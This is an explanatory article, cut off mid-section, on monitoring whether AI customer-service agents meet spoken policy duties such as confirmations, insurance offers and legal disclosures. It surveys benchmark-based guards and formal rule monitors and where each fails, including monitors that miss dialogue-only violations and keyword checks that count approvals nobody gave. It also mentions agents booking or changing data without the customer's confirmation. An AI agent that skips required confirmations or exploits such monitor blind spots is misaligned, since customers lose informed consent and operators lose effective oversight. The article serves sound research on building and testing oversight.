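# Checking What AI Agents Say Against Written Policy

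## What a policy can require an agent to say

Here, an AI agent is a language model that talks with a user and calls tools, which are small programs that read or change a company's data. The company tells the agent how to behave in a policy text, a document written in ordinary language that is normally part of the model's instructions. Some of its rules limit what the agent may do. For example, an airline may forbid changes to its cheapest tickets. Other rules govern the conversation. The airline may require the agent to list the details of a booking, ask about insurance, get a clear yes, and not to mention compensation until the customer does. These rules are communicative obligations, which the agent fulfils or breaks by what it says, asks or leaves unsaid.

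A program can supervise an agent's actions fairly easily, because a tool call has a name and a list of arguments that the program can compare with a rule. A program that runs outside the agent and allows or blocks its calls is an action-level monitor. Sentences are much harder for a monitor to check. An agent can offer insurance in many different wordings, and if it fails to make the offer, there is no sentence to inspect.

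### The agent, its tools and the trace

Much of the research on this problem uses the same small fictional airline. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) published its policy with *τ²-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by a second language model. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has twelve tools for working with it. Six make read-only calls, such as looking up a customer's profile or searching for flights. The other six make mutating calls, which change stored data by booking or canceling a reservation, changing its flights, passengers or bags, or sending a compensation certificate.

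In each turn, the agent either sends the customer a message or makes one tool call, never both. The trace is the ordered record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and results. Because messages and calls are separate entries in the trace, a monitor that receives only a booking call doesn't receive what the agent told the customer about the booking.

The airline's policy is only 167 lines long, but companies write far longer ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that policy prompts in commercial use can already reach about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A policy also doesn't have to be a single document. According to documentation from UK Government BEIS, a later banking domain of the benchmark spreads its policy over a knowledge base that the agent must search, so the agent may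 be required to tell the customer something it has never read about.

### Six kinds of obligation

The airline policy contains at least one example of each of the following.

| Obligation | Rule in the airline policy | What a checker has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Required statement | List the details of an action before updating the booking database | An agent message that should contain those details |
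| Required question | Ask whether the user wants travel insurance | An agent message that should put the question |
| Required confirmation | Obtain an explicit yes before the update | The agent's summary, the user's reply, and the call that follows |
| Verbatim message | After calling the transfer tool, send a fixed sentence | The exact characters of the message |
| Forbidden statement | Offer no compensation unless the user explicitly asks | Every agent message before such a request |
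| Truthfulness | Give no information that neither the user nor the tools provided | Every factual claim, against the rest of the trace |

One message is enough to fulfil the duty to ask about insurance. Any message could break a ban, so a checker must go through all of them to show that the agent complied. A confirmation requirement also depends on the customer's reply. Even if the agent asks correctly, it may not book if the customer answers "let me think about it".

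It is easy to check for a message when the policy specifies its exact wording. For example, an agent that transfers a customer to a person must send "YOU ARE BEING TRANSFERRED TO A HUMAN AGENT. PLEASE HOLD ON.", and we can check whether it did by comparing the characters.

Truthfulness is the hardest requirement, and the airline's rule only approximates it. The rule requires facts to come from the user or a tool, so an agent breaks it by stating a correct fact about air travel from its training. The agent can still repeat a customer's mistaken belief about her membership level without technically breaking the rule. Another line of the policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the agent to confirm the facts before offering compensation.

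Policies in other industries impose the same kinds of duties. The benchmark's retail agent must remind customers to check that they have named every item they want to exchange. Its telecom agent must confirm the price before adding data to a phone plan, and must check that the database shows a bill as paid before telling the customer that it is.

Even a short policy can leave it unclear in places what these duties cover. The airline's confirmation rule applies to actions that update the booking database and gives a list in brackets: booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin class, and updating passenger information. The list omits cancellation, although the matching sentence in the retail policy names it first. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which translates the airline policy into logical rules, resolves this by requiring confirmation before the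 agent uses any tool that changes a reservation.

That work sorts the policy by subject, into confirmation, cancellation, booking and baggage, modification, and compensation. Liu and colleagues, who want to train a policy into a model so that the policy no longer takes up room in the prompt, sort by difficulty. They separate facts, rules of behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions, because nested conditions caused the sharpest drop in their agents' success. Both schemes suit their purposes, but neither separates what the agent says from what it does. For example, "booking and baggage" includes both a limit of five passengers and a rule that the customer must have asked for a checked bag. A program can count the passengers in the tool call, but it needs the conversation to check whether the customer asked for a bag.

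### A booking that looks correct

The following case is invented, but every rule in it comes from the airline policy. A customer wants a one-way economy seat from Chicago to Philadelphia. The agent looks up her profile, searches for flights, and finds a morning departure at $142 and a later one at $177. It describes the morning flight in full, with date, times, cabin, passenger, price and the credit card it will charge, and asks whether to go ahead. It does not mention insurance. The customer answers "yes, but put me on the later flight", and the agent makes this call:

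```
book_reservation
  user         the customer's id
  trip         one way, Chicago to Philadelphia
  flight       the later departure
  cabin        economy
  passengers   1 (name and date of birth)
  payment      credit card in her profile, $177
  bags         0
  insurance    no
```

The agent failed to ask about insurance, and it listed the details of a flight it did not book. When the customer said yes, she also asked for a change, and she had not yet heard that the later flight costs $35 more. She may well not mind the $35, but the policy still requires the agent to list the details of the flight it is about to book and get her agreement to them.

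The call itself has no errors. The flight has seats, the passenger record is complete, the card is in the customer's profile, and $177 is the right price. But a more careful agent could make an identical call for the same customer. That agent asks about insurance, and she declines. She asks for the later flight, the agent lists it at $177, and she says yes. The problem is clearest in the insurance argument, where "no" means that the booking has no insurance, whether the customer turned it down or never learned that she could have it.

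Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), whose *PolicyGuard* is a verifier that reads the whole dialogue before a transaction, give this a precise form. Let A be the pending call, H everything that came before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A guard that receives only A has to give the same score after every history that ends in A. The score that minimises its expected squared error is the average of p over those histories, and even then its error exceeds that of the best guard with access to H by exactly

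E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ],

the variance in compliance among histories that end in the same call, averaged over all calls. Suppose that eight out of ten conversations ending in the call above contained a proper offer and a proper confirmation. The guard's best score is 0.8 every time, and its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, where a guard that knew the history could in principle reach zero. If the guard must simply allow or block, it either lets two bad bookings through or stops eight good ones. More computation on the call does not help.

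The result is a standard decomposition of error, as Kang and colleagues point out. It shows that a guard needs the history whenever different histories lead to the same call, but not that a language model that reads the history will judge it correctly.

A tool call can include an argument stating that the customer agreed, but the agent fills in that argument itself. In an airline task in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the customer asks for a later departure on the same day, and the agent must, under its instructions, explain any newly exposed fee before it asks for confirmation. The tool that commits the change takes an argument named "confirmed", which leaves a useful record of what the agent claimed at the moment of the change. But an agent that mistook "yes, but put me on the later flight" for agreement would also set the argument to true, so a monitor that relied on it would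 miss the mistake.

### How much of the policy needs the dialogue

Kang and colleagues also measured how much of the airline policy a guard cannot check if it receives only the call. They split the text by hand into 43 requirements, leaving out sentences that only give information, such as how many days a refund takes, and two reminders that the tools do not enforce the rules. They call a requirement argument-level if it can be checked using only the call's arguments and arithmetic or a fixed table, as with the limit of five passengers. A requirement is process-level if the check needs the dialogue or the result of an earlier read-only call. They found 14 argument-level requirements and 29 process-level ones, about two thirds of the total.

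The process-level label covers requirements that depend on dialogue, on a tool result, or on both, so 29 is not the number of rules about speech. Kang and colleagues mark which of these applies to each requirement, and the totals are as follows.

| Part of the policy | Call arguments suffice | Tool result needed, no dialogue | Dialogue needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global rules | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
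| Booking | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Modification | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 19 | 43 |

Ten requirements need a tool result but no dialogue. For example, the payment method must already be in the customer's profile, and basic economy flights cannot be changed. A guard that sees only the call's arguments cannot check these requirements, but a conventional program with access to the stored data can, without interpreting any sentences. The other 19 requirements depend on dialogue, 15 on dialogue alone and four on both dialogue and a tool result.

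Three of these 19 requirements should not count as duties of speech. The rule of one tool call per turn concerns the form of the agent's output, not its content. The rule against adding bags the customer did not request and the conditions for cancelling a flight do depend on what the customer said, but the agent breaks them by making a tool call. The remaining 16 can fairly be described as duties of speech. The ban on offering compensation for reasons outside the policy may also belong on the list. It carries the argument-level label, but an agent can make such an offer in a message without calling any tool.

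Kang and colleagues name three other borderline requirements, which they label process-level but a reader might call argument-level. Two of them concern the amount of a compensation certificate. Moving all three would change the totals slightly, to 17 argument-level and 26 process-level requirements, and lower the number involving dialogue from 19 to 17. Kang and colleagues invite others to dispute individual labels.

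These figures count each rule once, though some rules apply far more often than others. The rule that the agent must list the details and get a yes is one of the 43, but it applies to every booking and every change. The figures also describe only one synthetic policy, written for a benchmark. A conventional program could check much more of a policy that consisted mostly of price tables and limits.

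### Preventing, correcting and finding a violation

Suppose that some check does recognise what is wrong with the Philadelphia booking. Its use to the customer depends on when it runs.

A check that runs before the call reaches the database can prevent the violation, so that no booking is made and the card isn't charged. But the customer still has no flight, and an agent that receives only a refusal may try the same call again. The check can also help the agent correct the violation by returning a message that lists what is missing. In this case, the agent has not asked about insurance or told the customer the price of the later flight. The agent then asks about insurance, lists the right details and waits for her answer. If she declines the insurance and agrees to the price, the agent makes the same call again, and the airline should now allow it.

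A check on the finished trace can find the violation but not prevent it. By then the card has been charged, and the customer gains nothing unless the airline contacts her. But the check delays nobody and can use the whole conversation, and a reviewer who reads many traces may notice that the agent skips the insurance question every time a customer changes flights.

A monitor can enforce only some of these obligations by holding a tool call. The summary, the insurance question and the confirmation all have to come before a mutating call, so a monitor can hold the call until they are there. An improper offer of compensation does harm as soon as the customer reads it, so to prevent it the airline would have to check the message before sending it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier runs only on mutating calls and therefore does not examine a refund that the agent promises without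 calling a tool. The transfer sentence is due after its tool call, so when the agent omits it there is no later transaction to hold back, and the omission can be detected only in the agent's next message or in the finished trace.

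## Turning policy and legal text into checkable requirements

Before a monitor can hold back the Philadelphia booking, somebody has to turn the airline's policy into requirements that a program or a language model can check one at a time. The most important sentence here tells the agent to list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation. A human agent would know roughly how to follow it, but a checker needs more, including information the sentence doesn't contain.

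### The fields of a requirement

A checkable requirement about speech must specify seven things: who speaks, what triggers the duty, what the speaker must convey, by when, for which transaction, in what form, and what counts as evidence. The confirmation sentence contains two duties, so all seven must be specified for each.

| Field | List the action details | Obtain explicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
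| Who speaks | The agent | The customer, in reply to the agent |
| Trigger | The agent is about to update the booking database | The same |
| What must be conveyed | The details of the action, which the policy does not enumerate | Agreement to go ahead |
| By when | Before the call | After the details and before the call |
| For which transaction | The pending call | The pending call as the agent described it, though the policy only implies this |
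| In what form | Any wording | Explicit, with "yes" as the model answer |
| Evidence | Not stated; presumably an agent message in the trace | Not stated; presumably a customer message in the trace |

The policy is least specific about what "the action details" covers. On a strict reading, the agent must mention every argument of the call, since the airline will act on all of them. This includes saying that the booking has no checked bags, which many sensible summaries leave out. On a looser reading, the agent only has to mention the flight, the passengers, the price and the means of payment. The same message can pass on one reading and fail on the other, and the policy doesn't specify which one applies.

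Three groups of developers started from the same policy sentence but also filled in the transaction field quite differently. The hand-written airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation. The checklist that Kang and colleagues generated for their verifier requires the confirmation to come after a full booking summary. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *LEANGUARD*, a monitor whose rules are written in a language for machine-checked proofs. Their host program builds a proposal from the action, its arguments, the details shown to the customer and the current state of the data, and each confirmation can be used only once, for that proposal. If a customer confirmed one booking and the agent then made a second without asking, the hand-written airline rules would allow the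 second booking, but *LEANGUARD* would block it.

### Generating a checklist with a language model

Filling in these fields by hand is slow, so Kang and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.4, do it. Their four-step procedure takes the policy text and the list of tools as input and runs once for each domain.

1. The model sorts the tools into mutating and read-only ones. The checklist can cite the read-only tools as places to find evidence.
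2. For each mutating tool, the model writes a file of constraints and requirements. A constraint is a hard rule, such as the limit of five passengers. A requirement either names a read-only call that must have happened or describes something that must have occurred in the dialogue.
3. The model collects rules that span several tools, such as those on transfers to a human and on conversational conduct, in one general file. This file is for human reviewers. The verifier does not read it.
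4. A reviewing model compares each tool's file with the policy, corrects omissions and excesses, and keeps a log of its changes. Kang and colleagues report that this step catches roughly 5 to 10 percent of cases in which the second step invented or missed a requirement.

The booking tool's entries show how completely the procedure fills in the fields. The insurance entry requires the agent to offer travel insurance at $30 per person, and the evidence is that the agent asked and the customer answered yes or no. The confirmation entry requires the agent to list all the booking details and get an explicit yes. Because both entries belong to the booking tool, the verifier reads them when a booking call is pending, which sets the trigger and the deadline. But "all booking details" is no more specific than the policy's own wording, so the verifier must still decide what a complete summary contains.

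The insurance entry also goes slightly beyond the policy, which instructs the agent to ask whether the customer wants insurance but only implies that the agent should wait for an answer. Most people would accept that addition, but other additions are harder to defend, so the checklist needed an audit.

### What the audit found

Language models both wrote and reviewed the checklist, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was right. Kang and colleagues therefore audited it by hand. They looked in the checklist for each of the 43 requirements they had extracted from the policy, and in the policy for support for each of the checklist's 48 items. They graded a requirement as exact only if the checklist stated it explicitly and in a form a verifier could check as written.

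Of the 43 requirements, 34 were exact, eight were partial and one was missing. The missing one forbids a change of cabin class once any flight in the reservation has been flown. One of the partial entries covered the charge for a cabin upgrade but left out the refund for a downgrade. Another required the customer to supply the reservation number, although the policy lets the agent look it up.

Two of the 48 items had no support in the policy, and three more were partly stricter than the policy justifies. The checklist also allowed a gold member in business class three free checked bags instead of the policy's four, and repeated the mistake. An agent that followed it would charge such a customer $50 for a fourth bag that should be free. The reviewing model missed this mistake, although it is easy to catch by rechecking the table in the policy.

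One of the two unsupported items required a check that the reservation belonged to the customer. This may well be a good idea, but the airline's policy does not require it. The other required the agent to tell the customer, before making the call, that a refund reaches the original payment method within five to seven business days. The checklist similarly required the agent to disclose the price of insurance and that a travel certificate's remaining balance is not refundable. The policy states all three facts but does not require the agent to disclose them.

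The seven fields make the error clearer. The sentence about refunds fills only the content field, and the model invented the speaker, trigger and deadline. The mistake is understandable, because a considerate agent would tell the customer when to expect her money. Policies also often phrase duties as statements of fact, so grammar alone doesn't distinguish the two. But a verifier that enforced the invented duty would block a correct cancellation because the agent had not mentioned business days.

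A fact in a policy can still matter to what the agent says. If the agent tells the customer that the refund will take two days, it breaks the rule against giving information that neither the customer nor the tools provided, and the statement is also false. The fact limits what the agent can truthfully say about refunds if it mentions them. A checklist needs to list reference facts like this separately, so that a verifier can use them to judge the agent's statements without requiring the agent to state them. A company should also be able to require the agent to state a fact, as long as a person makes that decision.

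Kang and colleagues note that the unsupported additions all make the verifier more likely to block too much. The missing cabin rule makes it more likely to allow something it should forbid, because the checklist omits the prohibition. In their main configuration, the verifier also receives the full policy as the authoritative text and treats the checklist as advice. This limits the damage but does not guarantee that the verifier will follow the policy when the two conflict.

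The audit covers one checklist for one policy, and the people who built the system graded it themselves, settling disagreements by discussion. It measures how faithfully the checklist reflects the text, not how often each error changes a verdict. A small experiment by Kang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the wording can matter. They had two other models rewrite the airline checklist and ran each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both agent and verifier, on 26 tasks that required the agent to change data. With no checklist, the agent completed nine tasks in both of two trials. It also completed nine with a checklist written by Gemini, and ten with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference too small to rank the models.

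### Translating the policy into formal rules

A checklist in ordinary language leaves the final reading to the verifier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* moves more of the interpretation forward in time. Its system, FORGE, runs alongside the agent and evaluates rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. The confirmation rule for bookings looks roughly like this:

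```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "book_reservation"), not UserConfirmed().
```

The rule means that the monitor denies the action a if a is a booking and the customer has not confirmed. Once the monitor has a value for "UserConfirmed", the rule gives the same answer every time. The translation does not settle how to decide whether the customer's words amount to a confirmation.

Besides the hand-written rules, FORGE includes a pipeline in which a language model translates the policy into rules. The pipeline has two goals, coverage (every requirement in the text has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule has a justification in the text).

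The pipeline first splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every generated rule must include the number of the requirement it came from. A program can then list the requirements that have no rule and the rules that cite no requirement. This would expose an omission like the missing cabin rule, provided that the requirement was in the numbered list. It would not expose the invented duty about refund times if the pipeline had numbered that sentence as a requirement.

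To test whether a rule means the same as the policy sentence it came from, the pipeline gives the rule to a model that has not seen the sentence. The model describes the rule in ordinary language, and the pipeline compares this description with the sentence. A model that had seen the sentence might read the intended meaning into a faulty rule, and the comparison could then miss the error.

Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that translating back catches real errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turns written rules about who may access which data into a formal graph. After extraction, 31 errors remained. In 18 of them, the graph recorded a permission or duty only as one thing belonging to another, and a back-translation check found 17 of these. All 18 errors follow the same pattern, though, and a missing permission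 may be easier to notice than a condition that is slightly too strict.

The same work shows that a formal language can lose a duty even when the policy text is read correctly. Its strict export turns duties worded with "must" into permissions. A confirmation rule exported this way would permit the agent to list the details but would not stop it from booking without listing them. The system keeps obligations in a separate table but does not load that table into the program that enforces access.

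FORGE's pipeline then compares the rules with recorded conversations to catch errors that reading the rules alone would not reveal. For example, if a rule applies to messages with the role "customer" but the software labels those messages "user", the rule will never match anything and will not produce an error. The pipeline extracts assumptions about details such as these labels from the recordings and reports them with the rules.

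Finally, the pipeline runs the agent without enforcement and stops at each point where the monitor would have to allow or deny a call. A language model judge reads the policy and the conversation so far and gives its own verdict. The pipeline revises the rules until they agree with the judge, or until it concludes that the judge mislabelled the call. The translator and the judge use the same underlying model, so they may misread a requirement in the same way, and this check would not catch the error.

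### A rule that agreed with every example

The FORGE team ran the whole pipeline five times. Each run built a set of rules from conversations in ten airline tasks, and the team tested each set on three other tasks with five trials each. The hand-written rules succeeded in all 15 trials. Two of the five generated rule sets also succeeded in all 15, and the others succeeded in 14, 13 and 10. The five generated sets had an average success rate of 89.3 percent. Five sets from an earlier version of the pipeline averaged 85.3 percent, and only one of those succeeded in every trial.

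Seven of the eight failures came from a single task in which the monitor blocked a cancellation that it should have allowed. The airline lets a customer cancel on any of several grounds, and the reason for cancelling matters only when she relies on her insurance. The faulty translation made the reason a condition of every cancellation. In outline:

```
policy:       within 24 hours of booking
              OR cancelled by the airline
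              OR business class
              OR (insured AND covered reason)

translation:  covered reason AND (one of the grounds above)
```

The translation prevents a business-class customer whose plans have changed from cancelling, although the policy allows it. Some of the blocks also came from a second added condition, which required the customer's most recent message to confirm the cancellation.

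How much an error in reading a message matters depends on the rule that uses the reading. In the failed task, the text check did not recognise the customer's phrasing of her reason. The hand-written rules used a check with the same weakness, but it did no harm because they did not need the reason in this case.

All five translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. The error in this one went undetected because the construction recordings contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, one because the agent had not verified eligibility and two because the customer had not confirmed. A rule that denied every cancellation would have agreed with those labels. Catching the error would require recordings with at least one cancellation that the policy allows, and preferably one for each of the four grounds.

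The success rates are better at detecting rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax. The benchmark mostly scores whether the database ends up in the right state. The same work describes two retail conversations that earned full marks although the agent changed an address without asking for confirmation first. A translation that dropped the confirmation requirement could therefore score well. With only three test tasks, a perfect score also leaves most of the airline policy untested.

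### Reviewing drafted rules by hand

Sankar and colleagues use a language model only for the first draft. Their authoring aid proposes definitions from the policy text, and people review and correct the predicates and rules before the experiment begins. The benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies yield 45 rules, 14 of them for the airline, in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs.

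They formalise only the part of each policy that a tool-call monitor can enforce. This includes the confirmation requirement but not the ban on offering compensation unprompted in a message.

The rules still differ from the policy after human review. Two are stricter than the benchmark requires, including one that limits how often an agent may modify a retail order. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls in the experiments, 164 of which would have passed without these two rules. Sankar and colleagues knew about the difference and counted those calls separately, which most deployments could not do. An error the reviewers missed would also have stopped calls, and these would have been counted as successful enforcement.

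The proofs show that the monitor's decision follows from the rules as written, but Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not catch errors or omissions in the drafting. *interwhen* (2026) has the same limitation. Its system generates a specification from a policy, then a checking program in Lean, and then a proof that the program satisfies the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the text and that its rules do not conflict. This is much less work than writing the program, but the person must know the policy well enough to notice when the specification wrongly requires a covered reason for every cancellation.

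### Disclosure duties in law

A company can extract the requirements in its own policy perfectly and still miss duties that come from elsewhere. None of the 43 airline requirements requires the agent to tell the customer that she is talking to an AI, but Article 50 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has required this disclosure since 2 August 2026.

The same seven fields also fit two American laws. Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and concerns companion chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations with a user. The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (2010) predates these agents and remains in force. It applies to online sales with a negative option, in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as with an automatically renewing subscription.

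| Field | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) and (5) | Washington HB 2225 | Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider of the AI system | The operator of the companion chatbot | Whoever charges the consumer |
| Trigger | A system meant to interact directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | An interaction with the chatbot | An online charge through a negative option |
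| What must be conveyed | That the person is interacting with an AI system | That the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | All material terms; the consumer must also consent |
| By when | At the latest at the first interaction | At the beginning, then at least every three hours | Terms before obtaining billing information; consent before charging |
| For which transaction | None in particular | None in particular | The sale in question |
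| In what form | Clear and distinguishable, and accessible | Clear and conspicuous | Text that is clear and conspicuous; consent that is express and informed |
| Evidence | The interface as well as the trace | The interface as well as the trace | The terms as displayed, and the consumer's response |

The first row differs from the airline's policy because these laws apply to the business behind the agent, while the airline's policy applies to the agent itself. Article 50 requires providers to design the system so that people are informed, and a notice on the chat page could do that even if the agent says nothing. A checker that reads only the trace would then report a violation that had not happened, so applying the law also requires a record of what was on the screen.

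Some of the wording sets a fairly definite time. A program can find the first exchange in a trace and check that a disclosure appears no later than that. It can also check that the terms were disclosed before the message in which a customer types her card number. Even here, somebody has to choose which events count. Washington's three-hour interval runs during a continuing interaction, so somebody must decide whether a customer who goes to lunch and returns has continued the old conversation or started a new one. An airline that already has the customer's card in her profile may never obtain her billing information during the chat. The safest design would show the terms before the agent proposes to use the saved card, but a lawyer has to decide whether that satisfies the statute.

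A precise deadline can also be lost when a policy is converted into rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which turns policy documents into machine-readable rules, warns that its compact rule language may fail to capture constraints on time. It also warns about ambiguous and context-dependent language, which is common in the laws. Whether text is "clear and conspicuous" depends on its size, position, contrast and what else competes for the reader's attention. A trace that stores only characters cannot show whether a sentence appeared in the middle of the screen or behind a link. "Obvious", in Article 50, refers to what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would notice in the circumstances, which cannot be checked by comparing strings.

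Deciding which terms are "material" also takes judgement, and it again raises the problem of distinguishing facts from duties. Suppose that the airline's agent also sells a lounge membership for $99 a year that renews automatically. The company's policy mentions the renewal as a fact. The agent writes "Lounge membership is $99. Shall I add it and charge your saved card?", and the customer says yes. The agent passes a checklist that requires a price and an explicit yes. But most customers would want to know about the renewal before paying, and the federal statute requires the seller to disclose the material terms of such a sale. The checklist generator's tendency to turn facts into required disclosures would have produced the right duty here, although nothing in the policy supports that duty.

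A company can replace the open wording with narrower rules. It might require the agent to begin every conversation with a fixed sentence that identifies it as an AI, and to send the price, the renewal date and the way to cancel in a single message before it asks for consent. These rules have definite fields, and the fixed sentence is as easy to check as the airline's transfer message. The company's lawyers must judge whether the narrower rules satisfy the law, and must do so again when the law or the screen layout changes.

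## Deciding whether a message contains the required statement

Suppose the airline adds a rule to its policy that, before booking, the agent must tell the customer that the fare is non-refundable. The speaker, the deadline and the transaction are clear, but a program still has to decide whether what the agent wrote amounts to this statement. Any procedure that makes such a decision is a textual check.

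Even this short rule needs a more precise criterion. The agent must state plainly that the customer cannot get a refund on the fare she is about to buy, and any amount it mentions must be correct. The customer from Chicago is about to buy the later flight, at $177. The table lists seven invented agent messages, with the results of two very simple checks. One searches for the exact sentence "This fare is non-refundable." and the other for the word "non-refundable".

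| What the agent writes | Meets the requirement? | Exact sentence | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This fare is non-refundable." | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| "You won't get the $177 back if you cancel." | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| "No, not on this fare", after the customer asks whether she could get a refund | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| "This isn't one of our non-refundable fares." | No | Fail | Pass |
| "This fare may be non-refundable." | No | Fail | Pass |
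| "This fare is non-refundable, so you would lose the $142." | No, the amount is wrong | Fail | Pass |
| "This fare is non-refundable. We always refund people who ask, though." | No | Pass | Pass |

The exact search is right about four of the seven messages. The keyword search is right only about the first.

### Exact text and keywords

An exact search takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same message. A template adds slots to the fixed sentence, such as one for the amount. Both work well when the policy prescribes the wording, as with the airline's transfer message, but they reject every paraphrase. The last row of the table shows that even a perfect match isn't always enough, since the agent can take the statement back in its next sentence.

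A keyword search matches more wordings, and developers can combine keywords into patterns that allow for gaps and alternatives. It takes just as little computation, but somebody has to maintain the list. Call centres have used this method for years. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) says that supervisors usually listen to a random number of calls, and proposes transcribing the calls and tagging them with keywords instead. Its system then uses the tags to check whether the agent completed each step of a script. This suits outbound sales calls, where the script is rigid. Agents that write freely are harder to check, and Kang and colleagues criticise the keyword lists in an earlier monitor for the airline policy because they fail when the agent paraphrases.

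Short keywords can also match by accident. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor that recognised approvals by strings such as "ack". That string also occurred in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor counted approvals that nobody had given. Other patterns matched read-only calls, which the monitor counted as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks it flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered the share of harmless runs it flagged from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. These strings came from tool names, which vary much less than what people write to customers.

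A careful pattern list can avoid false matches and still miss many relevant statements. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 25 patterns to find places where a model's written reasoning mentions its hidden instructions. In a hand-labelled sample, every match was correct, but the patterns found only 72.3 percent of the mentions. A detector with this miss rate would wrongly stop more than a quarter of the messages that contain a required statement, or let through more than a quarter of the messages that contain a forbidden one.

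### Implied statements and extracted values

A text entails a sentence if a reader of the text would take the sentence to be true. A textual entailment model receives the agent's message and a sentence such as "The customer cannot get a refund on this fare", and scores three possibilities: the message implies the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The message passes the check if the score for implication is high enough. A fairly small model can do this, but it must run once for each pair of message and sentence.

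This handles "You won't get the $177 back" and should recognise the negated sentence as a contradiction. But "No, not on this fare" implies very little without the customer's question, so the model also needs to see earlier turns. Those turns can lead to false matches. If the agent said that the morning flight was non-refundable and then booked the later one, the conversation contains a sentence very close to the required one, but about the wrong fare. The required sentence should therefore name the flight. A model may also accept "It's a basic economy ticket" because such tickets usually can't be refunded, although the customer may not know that.

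Entailment would miss the wrong amount unless the required sentence included the right one. A program can check amounts more directly by extracting values from the message and comparing them with a tool result. For example, it extracts "refundable: no" and "amount: 142" from "This fare is non-refundable, so you would lose the $142". The booking data has "refundable: no" and "amount: 177", so the check fails, and its output identifies the field the agent must correct. The comparison takes little compute, although extracting the values may require a call to a language model. The check also catches clear but false statements, such as telling a customer that a refundable fare is non-refundable.

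Extraction fails when the fields leave out part of the meaning. "You might lose the $177" can produce the right fields if no field records "might". Extraction is also harder for spoken conversations. *May I Ask Who's Calling?* (2020) reports that production transcripts of calls lack digits, capital letters and accurate punctuation, so a program that looks for a dollar sign and three digits won't find "one seventy seven".

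### Classifiers and judges that read the policy

A company could train a classifier on thousands of examples of its refund statement, but it would have to repeat the training for every new rule. A policy-reading guard model avoids this by taking the rules as part of its input. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *DynaGuard*, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The model receives a list of rules and a conversation and returns a pass or fail, with an explanation if the developer wants one.

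To teach a model to follow rules it had never seen, the team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Some rules require the agent to make a statement, such as giving the address of a customer survey at the end of every conversation. Language models wrote conversations that followed or broke the policies, and GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time. The guard model learned the harder task of reading a whole policy and deciding whether the agent had broken any of its rules.

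A guard model can still miss an omission. The agent might send a polite and accurate summary of the flight, passenger, price and card but leave out the required sentence about refunds. Nothing in the message looks wrong, so the model has to detect that one rule in a long list requires a sentence the message doesn't contain.

An LLM judge is a general language model with no special training for the task. It receives the conversation and a written criterion and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Kang and colleagues' verifier does this for a list of requirements and marks each as met or not met. For the refund rule, a good criterion would specify how to treat hedges, whether an answer to the customer's question counts, and which flight the statement must be about.

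Some evidence from another task suggests that such details matter. *PolicyGuard: Prompt-Configurable Semantic DLP for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a filter for data leaks, unrelated to the verifier of the same name. Its judge classified 64.6 percent of 927 prompts correctly when given one line of instructions, and 96.8 percent when given the written-out policy. With irrelevant text of similar length, it classified 61.4 percent correctly, so the longer prompt alone did not produce the improvement. However, recognising secrets in a programmer's prompt may be easier than recognising a disclosure in a conversation.

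People need precise questions too. For one task in *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, research assistants read statements from about 400 companies on slavery and trafficking in their supply chains. They used a separate question for each of the five topics the law requires the statements to cover. A company could write its criterion the same way and give identical instructions to the judge and the people who check the judge's work.

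Judges take more time and money than string searches, but the amounts are small. The data-leak judge took a median of 0.67 seconds, although one request in twenty took 2.4 seconds or more. Decision models, which return one of a fixed set of answers with a probability for each, are a cheaper alternative. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026), a thousand requests on classification tasks cost $0.09 with the decision model Jev and $1.73 with the general model Gemini 3.8 Flash.

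*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, describes asking about each rule separately as easier for the model but more expensive than sending one request that covers the whole policy. Guard models that read the policy were competitive only on the benchmark's simplest level, and their performance collapsed when the rules depended on one another. For a single duty such as the refund statement, a separate question is probably worth the money.

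### Error rates and agreement

A textual check can make two kinds of error. A false block stops a message that meets the requirement, and a missed violation lets through a message that doesn't. If a flag means that the check reports a violation, the usual measures are:

```
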